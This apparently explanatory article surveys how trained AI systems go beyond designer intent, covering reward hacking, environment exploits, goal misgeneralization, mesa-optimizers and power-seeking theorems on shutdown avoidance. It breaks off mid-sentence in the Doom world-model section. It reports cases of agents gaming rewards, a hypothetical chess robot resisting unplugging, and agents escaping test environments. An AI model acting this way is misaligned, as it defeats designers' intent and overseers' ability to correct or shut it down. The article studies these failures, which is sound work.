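# How far a trained AI system can go beyond its designers' intent, and what limits it

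## What does it mean for a trained system to go beyond its design intent?

Design intent is the behaviour a system's designers want from it, including limits they took for granted and never wrote down. In ordinary software, departures from it are mostly bugs, where a programmer wrote the wrong instruction. Machine learning adds another source of departures, because developers choose a score and a procedure that raises it, and the procedure produces behaviour that nobody wrote. Some of that behaviour is better than anything the developers had in mind, and some of it raises the score in ways they would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Known cases range from a robot arm that flipped a toy brick instead of stacking it to language-model agents that got out of their developers' test environments in 2026.

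### How reinforcement learning works

Many of the best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as the position on a game board.
2. Its policy, the rule that picks the next action, selects one from the action space, which is the set of outputs the agent can produce at that step. The policy is usually a neural network, and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, determines what it does.
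3. The environment changes in response, and sends back a new observation and a reward, which is a single number.
4. These steps repeat until the episode ends, for instance because the game is over.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the policy earns more reward on average, and another episode begins.

Strictly, training pushes up the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. So training with a discount favours quick routes, whether or not anyone thought of speed as part of the task.

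An agent's environment is whatever receives its actions and returns observations and reward, including the underlying software and hardware. Mathematically, it is a single function that takes the current state and an action and gives the next state. The agent usually starts without knowing that function. The designers often don't fully know it either, because the function they wrote may differ from the one they meant to write.

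The same scheme fits current language-model agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model as the policy and its text output as the action. It notes that a second model can replace parts of the environment by supplying the next state or the reward. When the text is a command to a computer, the computer is the environment, as the board is in chess.

### Training searches, and a trained policy may or may not

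An optimiser is a process that searches a set of options for those that score high on some objective. Training is an optimiser that searches the possible settings of a network's parameters for those with high expected return. The network it produces is not necessarily an optimiser itself.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched through possible caps for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. A trained network can likewise be a large store of reactions that happened to score well. It can also run its own search, predicting the results of several plans and picking the one that does best by some internal criterion. The paper calls such a network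 a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and its criterion the mesa-objective, in contrast to the base objective used in training. Whether a network works this way depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its outward behaviour alone. How often present-day models do this is a separate, empirical question.

"The agent wants reward" is a risky shorthand. Training used reward to choose the policy, but once training stops, the network's outputs depend on its own workings, not on the reward function. Those workings may or may not contain anything that corresponds to reward.

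### Four sets of behaviour

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer implements, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does.

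Those three leave out the world in which the formula runs. Human players of a game observe all sorts of limits through common sense, but, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out, only the limits that somebody has actually implemented constrain an AI agent. It helps, then, to keep four sets apart:

- what the designers intended;
- what they wrote down, meaning the reward function and any explicit rules (the reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want);
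- what the environment permits as built, which fixes the reachable set: all the states the system could bring about with its actions;
- what the search finds, meaning the behaviour of the policy that comes out of training.

The behaviours that the search finds are always a subset of those the environment permits. Otherwise, these sets can overlap in any way. Designers can intend behaviour that the environment makes impossible, and an unintended behaviour can earn the full reward they specified.

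The search usually finds only a small part of what the environment permits, and how much it finds depends on the search method. In *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, Shu (2026) ran 66,150 trials of seven search methods on artificial problems with 101 candidate solutions each, few enough to check them all and identify the best. Three methods that stayed in the region where they started reached the neighbourhood of the best solution in about 21% of trials, while sampling from the whole space reached it in 99%. (Shu uses "reachable" for candidates that a search can get to within its budget, not for states that an agent can bring about in its environment.) These are toy problems, but in real systems too, a training run that finds no loophole is only weak evidence that none exists. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm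 may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a specification that was good enough for one system may not be good enough for a more capable one.

### A worked example on a 5 by 5 grid

An agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid of 25 squares and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the bottom-right corner, and then the episode ends. The designers picture the grid as a room with walls. The textbook version of such a grid, which the online simulation *Gridworld* reproduces, makes the walls explicit. An agent that tries to move off the edge stays where it was and loses a point.

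With walls, the quickest route takes eight moves, four to the right and four down in any order. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them (the number of ways to place four "rights" among eight moves) end at the goal. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal in eight moves about once in 936 attempts.

Now suppose the programmer mistakenly makes the edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving on the left comes back on the right. This is an easy mistake to make in Python, where taking the column number modulo 5 is a natural way to keep it in range but turns −1 into 4. The agent can now go left to the top-right corner, then up to the goal. Two of the 16 possible two-move sequences work, so an agent moving at random finds the shortcut once in eight attempts on average.

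The agent will quickly learn the two-move shortcut. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the eight-move route 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Without a discount, the two routes would score the same, but early in training the agent would still find the shortcut by chance far more often than the long route.

In terms of the four sets, the designers intended a walk across the room, and they wrote down "1 for reaching the far corner", which describes the goal well. The slip changed what the environment permits by letting the agent reach some squares sooner. Within two moves of the start, it can be on any of 13 squares instead of 6, and the goal is one of the additions. The search then found the best option available. Because the agent could always reach all 25 squares eventually, a description of the reachable set has to include time and route to capture this change, at least where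 designers care about them.

A trained system can surprise its designers without going beyond their intent. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo astonished expert players with Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. None of its designers had foreseen the move, but it fell within their intent because it was legal and helped win a game they wanted AlphaGo to win. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped brick on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that there is no objective way to tell good ones from bad ones. That seems right, because whether the two-move route is a bug or a clever discovery depends on whether the designers cared about the walls, and the code doesn't record that.

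### Three kinds of departure

The brick example involves a flaw in the reward. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the red block upside down also raises that face, and is much easier than stacking. A similar flaw would arise in the grid if the designers tried to help the agent by giving it a small bonus for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps away. The agent could then collect bonuses by stepping back and forth between two squares until the episode ended. Murphy gives the known fix: assign each state a potential Φ and make the bonus γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), so that the agent can't gain by going round in a loop.

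Flaws of this kind are hard to see from the reward alone, because the reward stays high. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives each of its small test environments a second score, a performance function hidden from the agent that measures the behaviour the designers want. Outside such environments, designers have no such function and usually rely on human judgement, which is also a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

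In the wrap-around grid, the flaw is in the environment. The reward is sound, but the agent collects it by a route that exists only because someone made a mistake or left something out when building the environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe such flaws as failures of abstraction, caused by details that never occurred to the designer. They expect such flaws to persist outside simulators. For example, the designers of a system that optimises traffic might assume, without examining it, that the routing software has no security holes.

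Both flaws lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues distinguish them by the fix: a flawed reward needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint. They also call the boundary fuzzy, and the grid is an example, since the designers could either restore the walls or penalize crossing the edge. The boundary blurs further when the agent can affect the computer that calculates its reward, because the reward function is then part of the environment and the agent can get a high score by overwriting it.

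A policy can also pursue a different goal from the intended one even when the reward and the environment have no flaws. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot always visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, steering skilfully around obstacles and repeatedly collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. That failure also led to a lower reward, since an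 agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1.

This can happen because training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. On the grid, "go to the marked square" and "go to the bottom-right corner" are such a pair as long as the mark stays in that corner. If the designers move the mark, the two objectives require different behaviour, and the policy may follow either. The formal result is only that training *may* produce a policy that follows the wrong one. According to Shah and colleagues, which one it follows depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

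More varied training helps. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up protective shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

The kinds can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the trained system may then generalise badly from that imperfect goal.

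### Reach and aim

These cases raise two easily confused questions: what a system can affect and what it is trying to bring about.

A system's reach depends only on its action space and environment, so anyone who knew both completely could work out the reachable set without looking at the policy. Its aim depends on the policy, and an outside observer can find it by changing the situation and seeing which result the behaviour keeps producing. The agent on the wrapped grid had an ordinary aim but more reach than its designers thought. The agent that followed the anti-expert had the wrong aim, though its reach was exactly what its designers expected. A system can also affect things it isn't aiming at, as when a robot knocks over a glass on its way to a mug.

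The word "aim" needs care because it can suggest desires. Shah and colleagues require only that one can view the behaviour as performing some task well, and they say the model need not represent the goal internally. That criterion alone would be too broad because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible. Experimenters can test this behavioural notion, but it can't distinguish a policy that plans from one that relies on well-chosen habits. The difference matters in unfamiliar conditions, where only a planner can work out new means to its end.

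The remedies also differ. Restoring the grid's walls shortens the agent's reach but doesn't change its policy. Moving the marked square around during training may correct the agent's aim but leaves the edges open. Good behaviour within a narrow reach also reveals little about aim. On a properly walled grid, a policy that would leave the room if it could behaves just like one that wouldn't, except perhaps for a few wasted moves against the wall.

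## Can a program that only plays a game pursue aims outside it?

A chess program has an aim in the behavioural sense, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that even an aim this harmless would lead a sufficiently advanced system to develop others, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems of any design unless explicitly counteracted.

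### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's example is a robot with a utility function, a numerical score for how good each possible future is, that counts the games it wins against good players. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any future in which that happens scores very low.
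3. An action that makes unplugging less likely therefore has a higher expected utility than one that doesn't, as long as it costs few games.
4. More computing power, money for chess tutors, copies on other machines and a more efficient search algorithm would also lead to more wins, so the robot will try to get them.
5. The utility function contains no penalty for harming people, so harm doesn't count against any of these plans.

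In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes how this reasoning leads a chess robot to break into computers, rob banks and kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. The robot protects itself only because it can't play chess when it is off, so it needs no fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew explained this point to friends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

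The argument applies less clearly to a program that can only output chess moves. Step 3 requires that the robot can take an action that makes unplugging less likely, and can work out that the action has this effect. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by "taking actions in the world". He adds that it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks or theorem provers, and that a capable system would treat barriers in its operating system as "problems to solve". A robot that has arms and knows about plugs fits this description, but an ordinary chess program may not.

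### The search-space reply

An unsigned blog post, REINS's *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, attacks the argument at this point. REINS was a research project on responsible intelligent systems, led by Jan Broersen at Utrecht University. The reply has three premises:

- The designers of a game program define the space it searches, and for a chess program that space is the game of chess.
- The program's goal has meaning only relative to that space.
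- Power supplies, extra computers and the opponent's health lie outside it.

REINS concludes that a chess program can't pursue such aims, however much computing power it has, and calls the idea "impossible by definition". It also denies that programs have goals at all, on the grounds that the goals belong to the people who write the programs. Its main argument doesn't rely on this denial. For the sake of argument, REINS adopts the "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had goals because the description is useful.

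AlphaGo is a good test case because it played better than the best humans and learned much of its play instead of following rules its designers wrote.

### What AlphaGo's search ranges over

AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves in human games and then improved by playing against itself, according to Robohub's *No more playing games*. This training produced a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016), the computer scientist Bart Selman called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and algorithmic search.

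The search builds a tree in which every node is a board position and every branch is a legal move. Before each of its turns, AlphaGo repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. It starts at the current position and works down the tree. At each node it takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, and u is a bonus roughly proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier passes.
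2. When it comes to the edge of the tree, it estimates who will win from there, using the value network and a fast simulated game.
3. It uses the estimate to update Q for every move on the path.

It then plays the move with the most passes.

Each node in AlphaGo's search tree records where the stones are, whose turn it is and a few other facts about the game, such as recent moves. It records nothing about the power supply, so AlphaGo's estimate of who will win is the same whether or not a technician is about to unplug the machine. More computing power would help AlphaGo win, as Omohundro argues, but no branch of the tree leads to more computing power. If somebody provides it anyway, AlphaGo searches more of the same tree.

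AlphaGo chose Move 37 against Lee Sedol through this procedure. It put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000, according to an article from the Prindle Institute. A move with such a low P gets a small bonus and few early passes, but AlphaGo chose this one because the positions that followed kept scoring well, which raised Q. The move was surprising because humans would rarely play it, but AlphaGo evaluated it entirely by its consequences on the board.

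Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, calls a domain "rich" relative to some level of intelligence if it is too large and irregular for that intelligence to check all the best strategies. Go is rich for humans, unlike noughts and crosses on paper. But a domain can be rich without offering strategies outside the game. A Go program can keep finding strategies that no human would have found, while considering only the stones. Noughts and crosses between two people in a room is rich despite its tiny board, because one player could bribe the other.

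We can see this limit without understanding AlphaGo's networks. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) points out that the program's knowledge is entirely implicit and that people can access it only by playing against the program. That makes it hard to explain why AlphaGo rates a move highly, but the way programmers encoded the nodes determines what its search can cover.

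### Where the reply stops working

Designers do define the search space of AlphaGo's tree, since programmers wrote the rules that generate legal moves. But the training process that adjusted AlphaGo's networks was also a search. Training runs games on real software and reinforces whatever scores well in that software. On the wrapped grid, the designers thought they had defined a room, and the agent learned to leave it. Designers define the space that training searches only in the sense that they build it, and what they build may differ from what they had in mind.

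Another problem with the claim that a goal has meaning only within the search space is that training doesn't depend on what a score means. Suppose AlphaGo's self-play code had contained a bug that made the program crash when a rare pattern of stones appeared, and recorded a win for whoever completed the pattern. Winning at Go still wouldn't mean anything outside Go, but training would have made the pattern more common. The policy would regularly have crashed the program by playing legal Go moves, even though no node in the search tree represented a crash.

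This imaginary policy can affect things outside the game, but it doesn't aim to. If someone fixed the bug, the policy would keep making the pattern and lose games, whereas a capable system that aimed at crashes would look for another way to cause one. So REINS is right that AlphaGo can't plan to interfere with its computer, but that doesn't rule out a game program learning to do so by accident.

Some goals also refer to things outside the game from the start. Omohundro mentions in his talk that a chess robot will have a register that holds the number of games it has won. Its designers may have meant to give it a goal about chess, but if they define utility as the number in that register, the goal is about a piece of hardware. The robot can then raise its utility by changing the number without playing any chess.

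A program's action space determines whether its search space includes power supplies and extra computers. AlphaGo can only name one of the 361 points on the board, pass or resign. A language-model agent outputs text, which can be any command if the agent has access to a command line. Suppose a user asks such an agent to beat a chess program that runs on the same computer. Besides submitting a move, the agent could start a stronger chess engine, overwrite the file that stores the position or copy its own files to another machine. All of these actions are in its action space from the start. The model has also learned from text about servers, plugs and cheating at chess, so it can represent such strategies. Whether it will carry them out depends on its aim, which can't be determined by definition.

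Learning on physical hardware raises the same difficulty, because the environment then includes the physics of the device, and the designers' description of that environment will be incomplete.

The post agrees that a chess algorithm that can also use strategies from outside chess would find the strategies Omohundro describes, but objects that bringing up such an algorithm is "begging the question". Someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

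After this concession, the two sides disagree much less than their tone suggests. Omohundro's claim that architecture doesn't matter is too broad if it covers programs like AlphaGo, because a system can treat a barrier as a problem to solve only if it can represent that barrier. But the search-space reply applies only to systems with narrow action spaces in environments without relevant flaws. It can't support the general conclusion in the project's own summary of its results, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, that warnings about AI taking over have "no ground".

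### Counting outcomes

A wide search space makes it possible for a system to avoid shutdown, but doesn't give it a reason to. Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give it one, because the goal is easier to achieve if the system stays on. This idea also has a mathematical version.

An agent might face a fork where the left branch leads to shutdown, a single permanent outcome, and the right branch leads to three other outcomes, any of which it can settle in. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might model that ignorance by drawing each outcome's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is on the right with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes on the right, the probability is 99/100, and with n on the right and m on the left, it is n/(n + m). The agent usually avoids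 shutdown here even though survival carries no special reward.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, develop this into a theory of what optimal policies tend to do. They define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the return from s onwards under the best policy, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

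If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state that lets the agent stay put or move to one other resting place has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three resting places the figure is 3/4, and with 99 it is 0.99. These values match the probabilities at the fork because, if the best outcome on the right has reward M, the chance that a uniform draw for shutdown falls below it is also M.

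Independent rewards are a strong assumption, and the main theorems do without it. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has just three final outcomes. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and eat either an apple or a cherry. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can go to these outcomes in six ways:

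| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Death is best in two cases and survival in four. In general, suppose one branch contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do on the other, and the agent can't reach either branch by another route. Then the larger branch is best under at least as many reassignments as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single inescapable state and there are usually many other states to end up in.

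In the full game of Pac-Man, an agent that stays alive can reach thousands of other final arrangements, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost. But this only means avoiding the "game over" state inside the maze. The model has no state in which someone switches off the computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to that. For closed games, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as the search-space reply.

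The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They give one example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't require them to be. They treat a decision procedure as a function that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. They call the procedure "retargetable" from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

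This covers some very crude procedures. One example has a setting from 1 to 6, and chooses death if the setting is 1 and survival otherwise. It optimises nothing, but it is retargetable from death to survival because changing the setting can change its choice. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player can move down, left, right or up, or jump. For a procedure that simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other four actions as favour going down.

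Training is also a procedure of this kind, since developers put in a reward function and get out a policy. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, and so will tend more strongly to seek power. Developers could presumably retarget AlphaGo's training to make it lose or capture as many stones as possible, but they couldn't make it keep its server running by rewarding board positions. So the counting again has no bearing on what happens outside the game.

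### What the theorems leave open

Developers don't choose reward functions at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that what an agent would do if its goals were rearranged therefore reveals little about how it will behave. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't show he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him noticeably more likely to commit one.

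Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. The later work on retargetability covers training, but it still counts settings without estimating how likely developers are to choose each one.

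Thorstad relies on the claim that intelligent systems with reasonable training will learn that disempowering people is worse than being switched off. As evidence that language models understand such harms, he reports that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Which goals training instils is also an empirical question.

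He also objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, random rewards put the best outcome in Dreamland with probability 97/100. If we accept this result, offering agents a Dreamland would be an easy safety measure. But it seems right that an agent would hardly care which sheep it was counting, which makes the number of states a poor guide to behaviour and weakens the original argument about shutdown. A useful count must cover outcomes that differ in ways the agent's goals respond to, and that requires some knowledge of the goals.

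Even if power is useful for most goals, agents may not pursue it. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems show at most a tendency to stay on and keep options open. Gaining power in this sense also doesn't always take it from others. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Tarsney expects more conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

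J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, doubts that power is a convergent goal. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open in his own formal work, but argues that disempowering humans could close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that power can be defined in a way that makes its usefulness a tautology.

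Tarsney offers a partial defence. He considers an agent with a random utility function and makes only weak assumptions about the probability distribution it is drawn from: the distribution treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function and gives zero probability to complete indifference. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and more besides. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, the agent will choose that position with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits the definition, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. The proofs are elementary, as Tarsney concedes,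 but they aren't tautologies, and the willingness to run risks is a substantive result.

But he also proves that no such ranking can cover every choice. For example, with four possible outcomes, option A might let the agent rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, while option B might let it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from option A and 5/6 from option B. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 from option A and 1/2 from option B. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

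*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive without assuming a distribution over goals. It concedes Gallow's point that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction.

Tarsney expects his results to be most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to seek such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the downsides of trying are too great. In a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

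## How do learned systems exploit gaps in their training environments?

The power-seeking theorems concern the incentives of capable agents, but most documented departures from designers' intent happened because the environment allowed something the designers had overlooked and the system learned to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues collect several such cases, partly in the experimenters' own words. Four of them involved a physics playground, a strategy game, a circuit board and a neural network that imitated a video game.

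### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The hiders earned 1 point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to rearrange boxes and ramps.

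Dharna and colleagues report that in early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor was endless, and the hiders learned to grab a wall during their head start and run away with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers had expected the game to stay in one place. They then walled in the play area and deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

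The teams then learned the kind of play the designers had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned what the researchers call box surfing. They moved a box to the locked ramps, used a ramp to climb onto it, and rode it across the arena to the shelter.

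Surfing was possible because of how the designers defined movement. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. The designers assumed it would be on the floor when it did so, but nothing in the environment required this. An agent on top of a box could grab the box and push itself along, and the box moved with it. The gap seems to have been in this movement rule rather than in MuJoCo's physics, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. The designers didn't close the gap. The hiders learned to lock every box before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

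Another trick did rely on MuJoCo's physics. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, the ramp went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub's summary of the work. Baker and colleagues leave preventing such exploits to future research.

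OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that it hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. If the team had stopped training at 300 million games, it would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that surfing was impossible. As on the wrapped grid, the designers understood what the agents were trying to achieve but underestimated what they could do.

### StarCraft agents that left the battle

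The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge tests whether agents can learn to fight as a team in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit of an army. Jakob Foerster, who took part in the first experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose during training and the researchers thought all was well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they had control. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which fought fairly well and won the battles for them.

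The designers had assumed that the agents would win battles through their own play, but the agents could use ordinary movement commands to make the built-in player take over at the boundary. The gap was in the software connecting StarCraft to the training code, not in the game's rules, so checking only the game would not have revealed it. The researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

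### A circuit that became a radio

In the hardware case, the search was an evolutionary algorithm, which tried many circuits, kept the best-scoring ones, and recombined and altered them to produce the next generation. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. The experiment therefore supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors.

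One part of the score rewarded a strong output signal. The other rewarded a frequency close to 25 kHz, and shrank if the frequency varied across 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds. Layzell had first tried rewarding only oscillation, but random connections between transistors almost never produce a working oscillator, so the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise.

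Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with an unstable frequency. These circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. The radio signals passed the test because it lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and they were steady enough over that time.

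The designers had assumed that a circuit would have to generate its own signal to score well, but the score didn't require that, and the laboratory contained another source. This case is on the border between a flawed environment and a flawed reward, because switching off the computers would have removed the signal, and a longer sampling time might have exposed it. Bird and Layzell did neither because they were interested in how new sense organs evolve and regarded the receiver as a discovery.

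Even the circuits that did oscillate depended on their surroundings in ways nobody had planned. Some stopped when a researcher unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Bird and Layzell argue that a sensor like the radio could not have evolved in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit. A simulation without flaws would have ruled out the radio, but it might also have ruled out the working oscillators. When the researchers simulated one of them, including all the stray capacitance they expected to find in it, it didn't oscillate.

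Like the bottle cap, the circuits did no searching themselves, and the evolutionary algorithm had no information about radio waves, only scores.

### Doom inside a neural network

Building a simulator by hand is slow, and running one can take a lot of computation. Researchers can instead train a neural network, called a world model or learned simulator, to predict what an environment will do next, and then train the agent inside that network.

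In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy to play a level of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained the policy, which had only 1,088 parameters, entirely within these predictions rather than in the real game.

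In early experiments with a simulator of Doom, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The simulator was close to Doom only in the kinds of situation covered by its training data, but the designers had assumed it was close enough to stand in for the game.

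Their remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. The network gives probabilities for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulator picks among the possibilities. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each one over 100 real games:

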